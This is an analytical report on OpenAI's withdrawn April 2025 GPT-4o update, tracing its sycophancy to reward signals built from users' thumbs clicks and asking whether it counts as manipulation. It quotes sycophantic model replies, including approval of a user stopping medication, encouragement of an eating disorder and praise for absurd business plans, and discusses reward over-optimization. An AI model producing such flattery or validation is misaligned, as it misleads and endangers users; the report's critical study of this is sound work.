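# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback: was it manipulation by indifference to reasons?

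## The withdrawn update and the question it raises

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and withdrew it within days. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI first published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, then a longer postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. In the postmortem, OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI internally called the update HH and the late-March version it restored GG.

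Some people would call this manipulation and others an engineering mistake. Deciding between the two requires knowing something about how a chat model comes to answer as it does, and about how manipulation differs from other kinds of influence.

### How a chat model comes to answer as it does

A chat model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with code that uses them to produce text one word or piece of a word at a time. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the start of training with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model fills the gap more or less at random. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly towards better predictions, over millions of sentences, until "right", "around" and "back" become the likely endings. Because several endings fit, chance plays a part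 in every answer, and the same question can get different replies. One screenshot of a bad answer is therefore weak evidence of how often a model gives such answers.

This stage, pre-training, produces a model that continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pre-trained, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with an executive order, an internet gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and a remark about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

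Engineers call those later stages post-training, and OpenAI described its own version in the postmortem. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which staff train the pre-trained model on a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, so that it produces similar text. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training program changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because this step requires only scores, not examples of the right answer, the model can end up with habits that no one wrote down or asked for.

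A score of this kind is a reward signal. For some tasks a computer can produce it, for example by checking whether the answer to a sum is right. Most conversation can't be checked this way, so developers collect people's judgements of which answer is better and train a second model, a reward model, to predict them. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need only be better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong. OpenAI listed several things that its own signals are meant to measure: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, a public document that OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

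The weight of each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. OpenAI has not published its mix, but invented figures can show the effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for how much users like it, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80 per cent of the total and liking for 20, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to 0.58. If each counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Changing only the weights in this way would push the model towards flattery across many thousands of training prompts.

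Every reward signal is a proxy for something developers cannot measure directly, such as whether an answer helped the person. Lambert writes that when training optimizes this proxy too hard, the score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. He calls this over-optimization and considers it unavoidable when the reward is a learned model of people's preferences. Developers commonly limit it by subtracting a penalty from the reward, *r* = *r*<sub>θ</sub> − *λD*, where *r*<sub>θ</sub> is the reward model's score, *D* measures how far the new model's output has moved from the old one's, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits good changes as much as bad ones.

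### What a thumb records, and what an A/B test compares

ChatGPT lets a user mark any answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training after a click, even if the user has otherwise opted out. The click itself carries very little information, because it rates one answer without comparing it to another or giving a reason. OpenAI observed, reasonably, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a user might click it when a recipe worked or when the model praised their poem.

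Users show approval by clicking, by picking one of two answers shown side by side, or by coming back the next day. OpenAI also uses approval to decide what to release. It runs A/B tests on a small number of users, giving a randomly chosen group the new version while another group keeps the old one, and compares the groups' thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because chance decides who gets which version, a clear difference between the groups most likely comes from the version.

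A trial that counts likes is a sound way to learn which version of a model people react to better, but it is a poor check on a model whose training already drew on the same kind of reaction. If training has moved the model towards answers that people like for bad reasons, the trial will rate it higher for that.

### Sycophancy

In ordinary English, a sycophant is a person who flatters the powerful for advantage. In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what will please the user, whether or not it is true or good for the user. Lambert defines it as over-agreeing with a user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, even at a cost to truthfulness. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the episode by four former US government technologists, uses older wording, saying that such a model will "single-mindedly pursue human approval". That phrase suggests that the model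 has an aim. Lambert's definition describes only the model's answers, so it is the safer starting point when the model's aims are in dispute.

An answer is sycophantic when it follows the user's wishes where it ought to follow the facts. A pleasing answer can still be honest, because praise can be deserved. According to the Model Spec passages that Georgetown Law quotes, the factual part of an answer should not change with how the user phrases the question, and someone who asks for criticism of their work should get a firm sounding board rather than a sponge that "doles out praise".

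Warmth is also distinct from sycophancy. Lambert gives two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then suggests one practice run and picking one or two points for the audience to remember. The second is kinder, and its advice is at least as good. Complaining that the April update was too nice would therefore miss what was wrong with it.

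### Giving reasons, and other ways of moving people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The person being persuaded has room to reflect, and changes their mind only if the evidence holds up to their scrutiny.

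*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another, and who has run out of reasons to give her. Suppose Tonya means to leave her savings in the bank and Irving wants them for his restaurant. He can show her the accounts, the lease and the revenue of similar places nearby. If the accounts are bad, Tonya can see that, and this method works against him. He can instead tell her that she has a rare nose for business and that her cautious friends have never understood her, and hope the flattery persuades her. The flattery works equally well whether the restaurant is failing or thriving. The article lists similar tactics, such as charming Tonya, exaggerating the advantages, and putting her in a mood that makes the choice seem more fitting than it is.

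Influence that doesn't work by giving reasons can still be innocent. The gentle reply to the panicking speaker works partly by calming them down, and hardly anyone would object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out that if every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion were manipulation, and all manipulation were wrong, nearly all influence except argument would be wrong. The line between innocent and manipulative influence must therefore fall somewhere within non-rational influence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about where.

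### Why the April update is a hard case

Irving is easy to judge because he wants Tonya's money and picks his method to get it. Common definitions of manipulation include such a purpose. For Akbulut and colleagues, a manipulator influences a decision by "deliberately" getting round a person's capacity to reason. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often use the term to mean "influencing someone in order to achieve a goal" without their full awareness or understanding.

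Nobody is known to have played Irving's role in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that the update reinforced negative emotions and urged impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended". The company has an interest in saying so, but the outside reporting does not contradict it. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a training mix that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. They describe no plan to make anyone angrier or more reckless.

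OpenAI's staff did intend other things. They wanted a personality that felt more intuitive, according to OpenAI's first post, and they tracked how many users came back each day. They also released the update after some in-house testers had found it slightly off. Wanting people to like a product and return to it is different from wanting them to believe or do any particular thing. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed how much the company knew about the risk beforehand among the open questions. Whether a language model can itself intend anything is also disputed, and a verdict that depended on settling that dispute might take a long time.

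The update still influenced users, though the evidence is stronger for what they did than for what they believed. In the A/B test, users preferred the April update's answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The evidence about beliefs consists largely of individual reports. The same two journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but those cases come from 2025 as a whole and involve more than one version of the model, so they cannot simply be attributed to an update that was live for a few days.

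Intent and harm are both poor tests of whether the update was manipulative. Requiring intent settles the matter by definition, and would clear any system that learns to influence people by trial and error, however well it learned. Harm is a poor test because it can also follow from honest advice. For Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation wrongs a person through the process, by undermining their reasoning, whether or not it leads to a bad outcome.

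The question is whether the April update manipulated its users even though nobody is known to have meant it to. An argument that it did would have to rest on something other than intent. The leading candidate is the reason-indifference account, which holds that influence is manipulative when whoever or whatever selects the method does so without regard to whether it shows the person real reasons. Even if the update was manipulative, it would still be an open question who deserves blame, and how much.

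This report reaches a verdict in six steps. Their order matters because the report must establish how the model behaved before testing whether that behaviour was manipulative, and form a view of the cause before judging the remedy.

1. Establish what the April update did to the people who used it, and keep its answers apart from those of earlier and later versions.
2. Find what the behaviour was selected for, both in training, where scores shaped the answers, and at release, where OpenAI picked this version over others.
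3. Check that explanation against controlled experiments, since OpenAI called its own account an early assessment.
4. Choose a test of manipulation that does not need intent, and choose it on its merits, before seeing which way it would decide this case.
5. Apply the test to the April answers kind by kind, because unearned praise for a business idea and encouragement to act on an impulse may come out differently.
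6. Judge whether OpenAI's changes dealt with the cause or only with the version that had caused the embarrassment.

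## Establishing what the update did to its users

Most of what outsiders know about the April update's answers comes from screenshots that users posted while it was live. OpenAI undid the update in two steps, first by giving the model new instructions and then by rolling it back. A screenshot from Saturday and one from Tuesday may therefore show different versions, so this section begins with the dates.

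### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday, according to its postmortem. That Friday its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users learned little else about it. OpenAI later conceded that it had expected the change to be subtle, had not announced it proactively and had put too little information in its release notes.

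Users began complaining almost at once. Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users* (2025), an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, dates the most popular screenshots to the weekend of 26 April. On Saturday, a Reddit user posted a reply telling them they had just said something deep and were "1000% right", and the post drew more than 26,000 upvotes in two days. On Sunday, another user complained to the model about its flattery, and it complimented him for noticing. "Glazing", slang for heaping praise on someone, became the usual word for this behaviour. That weekend, in a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, a member listed the top Reddit posts of the previous 12 hours. One poster asked whether ChatGPT was "love bombing" them, and another said the model had accepted them as a prophet sent by God in fewer than six messages.

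Altman first replied to a critic that "yeah it glazes too much" and promised a fix. On Sunday 27 April, he wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he thought parts of them were very good. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) confirms the date.

Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. This is quick to do because it doesn't change the model's weights. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and that the company had "found an antidote" (VentureBeat, 2025). On Monday 28 April OpenAI started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company was trying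 to keep the service stable. Gerken reported for the BBC, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, that free users lost the update first and paying users later. Everyone was back on the older version by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). OpenAI published its first post that day and its postmortem on Friday 2 May.

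Screenshots from Saturday and Sunday are the best evidence of the update as OpenAI released it. A user on Thursday or Friday might still have had the March version, and a user on Monday or Tuesday might have had the April model under new instructions or the March version again.

### The answers people published, by kind

In its postmortem, OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, but it published no examples. Users and journalists did, though far more for some behaviours than for others.

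Flattery is the easiest to document. VentureBeat reproduced an exchange in which Josh Whiton, who describes himself as an AI philosopher, asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled and ungrammatical English. The model called him "unusually sharp" and estimated his IQ at 130 to 145, higher than at least 98 per cent of people. Besides being kind in tone, the reply gave a figure that a few misspelled lines could not support. When another user remarked that a vase reminded him of a Czech photographer's work, the model called him "an absolute bloodhound of beauty", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), an item in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

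The exchange about a soggy cereal cafe is milder and harder to trace. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that one user mockingly asked whether such a cafe was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Their article appeared seven months after the update. They do not name the user or date the exchange, and they quote only those two words, so the reply may have gone on to list serious drawbacks. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Asking GPT-4o to judge increasingly terrible business ideas*, members discussed a similar test in which Matt Shumer offered GPT-4o worse and worse ideas until it turned one down. One member thought this had taken four tries. The cereal cafe may have been among Shumer's ideas, but nobody in the thread mentions it or says which version of GPT-4o he was using.

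A second business idea is much better documented. In a blog post of 30 April, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted at length from the model's reply to a Reddit user's plan to sell excrement on a stick as a joke gift. The reply called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and praised the user's thinking on production, safety and marketing. The user also published the prompt, so anyone who doubted the screenshot could have tried it while the update was live. According to the title of the Reddit post, the model also told the user to put $30,000 into the idea. That would be a clear case of urging an impulsive action, but the passage Willison quotes contains only the praise.

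The example that alarmed people most was about medication. According to CNN (2025), a user wrote "I've stopped my meds and have undergone my own spiritual awakening journey", and the model replied "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." Gerken, reporting for the BBC, traced the exchange to a person describing it on Reddit, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. Live Science took the exchange from the BBC, so some of the coverage that seems to corroborate it repeats a single anonymous post. The poster may have been a Reddit user called Trevor050. Engadget reproduced an X post of 27 April that credits Trevor050 with a screenshot and calls the model the most misaligned yet released, and *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?* lists a Reddit post with nearly that title. But Engadget's text does not describe the screenshot, so this identification is a guess.

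The user in that exchange had already stopped the medication, so the reply approved of the decision rather than urging it. That is still dangerous, because approval can discourage someone who has just stopped from starting again. The two sentences CNN quotes include no question about which medicine it was or whether a doctor had agreed.

This exchange is easy to confuse with another one about medication. VentureBeat reported on Monday 28 April that the X account AISafetyMemes, which it described as often critical of AI, had posted an "example prompt" from a user who had stopped their medication and left their family, believing that relatives were sending radio signals through the walls. The model answered "good for you" and "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Since the message was an example prompt, this was a test and not a real plea for help. The post also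 appeared after OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night. If the account ran the test on Monday, the reply is better evidence of the weakness of that first fix than of how the update behaved as released.

OpenAI did not explain what it meant by "doubts". If the word covers suspicions about other people, the radio-signals reply is a published example. If it means a person's doubts about themselves, none of these exchanges fits. The nearest report is second-hand. VentureBeat quoted a Reddit user who said that ChatGPT now told a friend with relationship trouble that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. If accurate, the story would cover validated doubts, reinforced negative emotions and an impulsive action, but it contains none of the model's words.

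Reports that the model encouraged anger don't include the text of its replies. Gerken mentions screenshots in which the chatbot supposedly praised a user for being angry at someone who had asked for directions. An X user quoted by VentureBeat said a conversation had ended in an endorsement of terrorism, but VentureBeat did not print the replies. Reinforced negative emotions are no better documented. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, Bloomberg reported that someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked the model to encourage it, and the model did. This is among the most serious of the reported answers, but it shows the model encouraging a harmful habit, not deepening someone's sadness or fear.

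The evidence on anger and negative emotions comes largely from OpenAI's own account. That account is better evidence than it might seem, because the company was monitoring usage and internal signals as well as complaints, and it had little to gain by admitting to more than the flattery most people were laughing at.

### How far to trust the screenshots

People post what they find striking, so an ordinary, sensible answer was very unlikely to collect 26,000 upvotes that weekend. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. They treated changes in topics as changes in what users found worth sharing, usually because it was novel or provoked strong feelings. They also warn that Reddit users are younger, more often male and better educated than the general population.

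ChatGPT's scale makes the selection worse, because it had about 500 million weekly users at the time. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose each user received one reply while the update was live. If one reply in 100,000 had been outrageous, there would have been 5,000 of them, enough to fill social media for a weekend. If one in 100 had been, there would have been five million, and social media might have looked much the same. The screenshots therefore prove that the update could produce such answers, but not how often it did. OpenAI monitored early usage that weekend and could presumably have estimated a rate, but it has not published one.

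Many of the best-known prompts were also provocations. One user, for example, told ChatGPT a made-up story about diverting a trolley to save a toaster, sacrificing three cows and two cats. Such tests are still useful evidence, because the model receives only text, and a sincere person who typed the same words would get answers from the same range. The person who faked an eating disorder therefore learned something about what a real sufferer might have read. But jokers choose their words to get a reaction, and few sincere users would have written those messages.

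Retellings have also exaggerated some of the answers. Gerken reported the toaster user's claim that ChatGPT had praised the choice. In the wording CNN printed, ChatGPT was less approving. It told the user they had made a clear choice and added, "That's not 'wrong' — it's just revealing." A reader could take "revealing" as a mild rebuke. ChatGPT avoided a judgement that almost anyone would have made, but that is a smaller failing than praising the choice.

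A screenshot also leaves out what came before it. ChatGPT can draw on earlier messages, saved custom instructions, and its memory of previous conversations. OpenAI wrote that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. In the case of the prophet story, a member of OpenAI's forum claimed to be the person who had "set gpt to find fellow prophets", and then posted ChatGPT's long explanation that critics had not seen the full conversation. The explanation is worthless as evidence, because a chat model asked about its own behavior writes a plausible account and cannot inspect its training, but the point about missing context is correct. Another user complained, in a post quoted by VentureBeat, that the model was ignoring custom instructions, while a forum member found it much the same as before, only chattier.

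Direct measurement would avoid most of these problems. Researchers usually test a model through its API, which lets a program send it the same question hundreds of times, with no memory or saved instructions, and then count the sycophantic replies. Nobody appears to have published such a test of the April update. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the later campaign to keep GPT-4o available, OpenAI announced on 27 March 2025 that developers could use the version then in ChatGPT under the name chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI made no comparable announcement for the April update, and it closed that access point in February 2026.

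Tests of other versions cannot fill the gap. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) audited GPT-4o as OpenAI was serving it in early October 2025, five months after the withdrawal. The audit also shows that results carry over poorly between dates, since its measurements of GPT-5 through the API were the reverse of those another group had obtained in mid-August, weeks earlier. Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what sycophancy tests would have shown had OpenAI run them before release. Only the company could now answer that question for the withdrawn version.

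The best outside check on the screenshots comes from testing done before any of them appeared. Members of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, tried the update before release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they found it too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. These testers were not seeking upvotes, and no viral post had shaped what they looked for. Their complaint matches what the public noticed a few days later. It is evidence of a general tendency towards flattery and validation, but it does not cover medication, anger or impulsive spending.

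### The March version as the comparison point

Both of OpenAI's accounts describe the update by comparison with other versions. The postmortem calls it "noticeably more sycophantic" and the version that replaced it more balanced. How much the update changed therefore depends on the behavior of the March version, which was also sycophantic.

The plainest sign that the sycophancy began before the April update is that Altman referred to "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count the March version among the sycophantic ones. OpenAI kept that version because returning to an older model would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, written while the April update was live, Goedecke said people had been mocking OpenAI's models for sycophancy "for months". He had already advised users to pretend that their work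 was someone else's to get an honest opinion of it. Know Your Meme also notes complaints from before the update.

Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. The newsletter *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from November 2024, which would mean that OpenAI undid the March changes too. The New York Times account, in which OpenAI went back only to the March version, is more credible. It draws on interviews with employees, explains why the company stopped at March, and agrees with OpenAI's postmortem, which says the company restored the previous version. The newsletter may have relied on the dated versions that OpenAI offers to developers. In late March, OpenAI had only promised to bring the newest improvements to a dated model.

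The choice of comparison affects how much blame falls on the update. Suppose the March version had endorsed a hopeless business plan in 30 attempts out of 100 and the April update in 50. The update would then account for only 20 of the 50 April endorsements. These figures are invented, because nobody has published the same prompts run on both versions. CNN came close when its reporter Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT after the rollback whether she was a god, and it replied that no evidence supports the idea that any human is literally a deity. Her test doesn't show that the rollback fixed the problem, because she asked a single direct question, while the Reddit user had built up to the claim of being a prophet over several messages.

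Anecdotes about the restored version conflict. Two weeks after the rollback, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found little evidence that OpenAI had fixed anything. NDTV's *ChatGPT Talks Man Out Of Quitting Job For 'Awful' Business Idea* describes a Reddit user whom ChatGPT told, a few weeks after the update, that his venture was not worth leaving his job for. Neither shows how often the restored version was sycophantic, for the same reasons that the April screenshots do not show this for the update.

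Dai and colleagues found that posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about becoming emotionally attached to it, started to rise soon after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, almost a year before the April update. The update may have shaped the bad answers some people got when they confided in ChatGPT that weekend, but people were already in the habit of confiding in it.

If the March version was already sycophantic, something new in the April training can explain only the increase in sycophancy. The flattery users saw before 24 April, and again after the rollback, must have had an earlier cause.

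## Tracing the behaviour to what was rewarded and what was released

OpenAI's public explanations are almost entirely about the increase in sycophancy that came with the April update, not the flattery before it. They also leave out most of the figures needed to check them.

### What OpenAI and its staff have said about the cause

In its first post, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and that the model had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It did not mention a new training signal, and it mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks only as something it routinely uses to teach its models to apply the Model Spec.

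Three days later, OpenAI's postmortem gave a longer and more guarded explanation. The April update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". One example was an additional reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks (the thumbs signal). OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers, and so had "likely" amplified the shift.

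OpenAI's hedges matter, but later readers left them out. Georgetown Law wrote without qualification that OpenAI "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics", and quoted the sentence about the primary reward signal without the words "we believe". OpenAI had written that it added a signal, that this was one of several changes, and that it was still working out what happened.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries tell a simpler story. After the teams that work on ChatGPT met on Monday 28 April, various teams examined the parts of the update and found that "the culprit" was training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI (2025) gave a similar account in a July episode of its podcast. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the company had trained the model to answer in ways that would draw more thumbs-up clicks, and that this sort of thing, "if balanced incorrectly", can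 make a model more sycophantic.

These accounts broadly agree, but they all come from people inside one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be. The newspaper's account deserves the most weight on this point, because some of its employee sources spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs and had no obvious reason to repeat the official version. The accounts differ on whether the overweighted clicks were enough to cause the sycophancy on their own or did so only in combination with the other changes.

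OpenAI's two posts also leave it unclear whether training on clicks was new. The first describes it as normal practice, while the postmortem describes an "additional" signal introduced with the update. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Both descriptions could be true if OpenAI had previously used clicks indirectly, such as to choose training examples, and in April turned them into a score. If clicks had already shaped the March version, though, rolling back to it did not remove their influence.

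Users' approval had reportedly entered GPT-4o's training by another route too. People involved in the work told the Wall Street Journal, in a report reprinted by To Vima, that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their own queries and used their choices to train updates to the model. This is a good candidate for the earlier cause of the flattery. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, reports a remark by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Someone who submits their own business plan and then picks between a frank reply and an admiring one has more at stake than a stranger would, because the replies are about them.

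This complicates OpenAI's claim that the primary reward signal held sycophancy in check. The company has not disclosed what goes into that signal. If it was based partly on users' choices between answers, it also measured approval, and it restrained sycophancy only relative to the thumbs signal.

### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals from before or after the update, or explained how it converted clicks into scores. Lambert's attempt to work out that conversion is the most useful guide available.

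A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the model until *σ*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) is close to the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B, where *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Lambert infers that OpenAI instead trained a reward model to predict a thumbs click from one answer at a time. In the same notation, *σ*(*r*) would then estimate the probability of a thumbs-up. He calls this unusual but sees no reason it would be impossible.

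If he is right, the method has a weakness that pairs mostly avoid. In a pair, the same user compares two answers to the same question, so a preference for one comes from a difference between the answers. Single clicks come from different people asking about different things. Suppose that people who share poems are in a better mood than people fixing broken code, and click thumbs-up more often. Poems also attract more praise. A model that predicts clicks could then learn to link praise with thumbs-up partly because of who was asking, and reinforcement learning would increase praise in answers about code. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this happened.

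OpenAI could retrain the April update without the thumbs signal and give both versions the same prompts, which would be more informative than the weights. It has not published such a test, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe staff examining the update's components, not retraining the model with one left out.

OpenAI probably has models that come close to isolating the effect of the thumbs signal. It wrote that it often tests many minor adjustments independently and then combines them into one model, and the newspaper describes many candidates with slightly different recipes. Some of those models presumably had the thumbs signal without some of the other changes. Each change "looked beneficial individually", but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the thumbs signal might have made a model noticeably more sycophantic by itself without anyone measuring it. The claim that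 the changes caused the problem only in combination therefore needs more support than OpenAI has given.

Some of the missing records may reach investigators. On 12 June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena that covers sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If investigators obtain the training weights, they would not have to make them public.

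### How two tolerable changes can combine badly

The mechanism in the postmortem is easier to judge with numbers. All the numbers below are invented, because the real ones are secret.

Someone asks ChatGPT about a weak business plan, and the model writes two answers. The candid one lists the faults. It scores 0.8 on the primary reward signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal. The flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight of the thumbs signal, the primary reward signal has the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, and the total is:

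total = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × thumbs score

Without the thumbs signal, the candid answer scores 0.8 and the flattering answer scores 0.5. With *w* at 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 and the flattering answer scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62, so the candid answer's lead shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06.

Now suppose another change in the same update raises the flattering answer's primary score from 0.5 to 0.6. Memory might have this effect if whatever produces the primary score rated replies as more helpful when they mentioned the user's earlier projects. The flattering answer now totals 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 and wins by 0.01.

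| Changes in the update | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| Thumbs signal only (weight 0.3) | 0.68 | 0.62 | Candid |
| Other change only | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.69 | Flattering |

An engineer who tested each change alone would have found the candid answer ahead both times. It falls behind only when the two changes are combined, as OpenAI suggested.

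The result flips at the weight *w* where the two totals are equal. Before the other change, the candid answer's total is 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4*w*, so the tipping weight is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. After the change, the flattering total becomes 0.6 + 0.3*w*, and the tipping weight falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. In general, the tipping weight is *g* / (*g* + *t*), where *g* is the candid answer's lead on the primary reward signal and *t* is the flattering answer's lead on the thumbs signal. A smaller *g* therefore lowers the weight that the thumbs signal can safely have.

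On these numbers, the newspaper's explanation and OpenAI's can both be right. If *w* was above 0.375, the weight on clicks would be enough by itself to produce flattery. If it was between 0.29 and 0.375, the other change would be needed too. In either case, an engineer looking at the finished model could truthfully conclude that clicks had too much weight, because lowering *w* to 0.25 would have put the candid answer ahead again, 0.70 to about 0.68. So "we weighted the clicks too heavily" correctly identifies a fix but may leave out part of the cause.

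The example also makes the thumbs signal look safer than it probably was. Training rewards any variation in the model's writing that raises the total, however small, rather than choosing between two finished answers. In the slides for *Lecture 9* of his post-training course, Lambert gives his intuition that reinforcement learning "will always optimize the easiest objective to move", and he thinks this is why the signal from user feedback overpowered the primary rewards. Improving the primary score may require better knowledge of restaurants or tax law, but the model can add a compliment in one sentence.

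Suppose the model keeps its list of faults but opens by calling the user a visionary. The primary score falls from 0.8 to 0.75, because the compliment is untrue, and the thumbs score rises from 0.4 to 0.7. At a weight of 0.3 the total is 0.735, compared with 0.68 for the plain candid answer. The flattering answer scores higher at any weight above 0.05 / 0.35, or about 0.14. Mild flattery therefore raises the total score at weights far below those at which the model would start recommending the bad plan. If the real training worked anything like this, flattery should have been the most common fault, and endorsement of terrible decisions should have been rarer. The published answers fit that pattern, although people's choice of what to post would produce it too.

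Lambert distinguishes this failure from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Developers catch overfitting by testing the model on examples they held back from training. That test doesn't detect over-optimization, because an over-optimized model gets better at earning the reward on new prompts too.

### The system prompt as a rival cause

Aidan McLaughlin said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, which points to an explanation unrelated to rewards. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) gives both wordings, which Willison got from a well-known jailbreaker, someone who uses trick prompts to get round a model's restrictions. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", while the new one told it to be warm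 but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

The old instruction might have caused trouble, because a model that mirrors its user would meet excitement about a bad plan with more excitement, and anger with more anger. That would explain some behaviours that praise alone does not, including fuelling anger, which OpenAI admitted the model did.

The evidence is against the system prompt as the main cause. Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase about matching the user's vibe was not to blame, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. An instruction that was already there cannot by itself explain a change that began on 24 April. OpenAI also replaced the whole model the day after changing the prompt. It did not name the prompt as a cause in its postmortem, and described the prompt change only as a quick way to mitigate the harm.

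The instruction may still have contributed. If training had already pushed the model towards pleasing people, it might have gone further than the March version in following an instruction to match their mood, just as two changes combined in the example above. Lambert writes that OpenAI updated the system prompt as well as the weights for this release, so the sources disagree about whether the prompt stayed the same. Testing the March version and the April update under both prompts would separate the effects, but OpenAI has not published that comparison either.

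### Whether anyone wanted the flattery

Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people he knows in AI thought OpenAI made the change intentionally and reversed it only because of the reaction. He disagrees and calls it a simple training and evaluation error.

According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said that ChatGPT's developers had trained it to flatter people because users are extremely sensitive to honest analysis of their personalities. He added that a separate, more honest model would have been too expensive. Parakhin did not work at OpenAI, and his claim is about ChatGPT's flattery in general. If he is right, this would help explain the March version, but not why OpenAI's own staff found the April update excessive.

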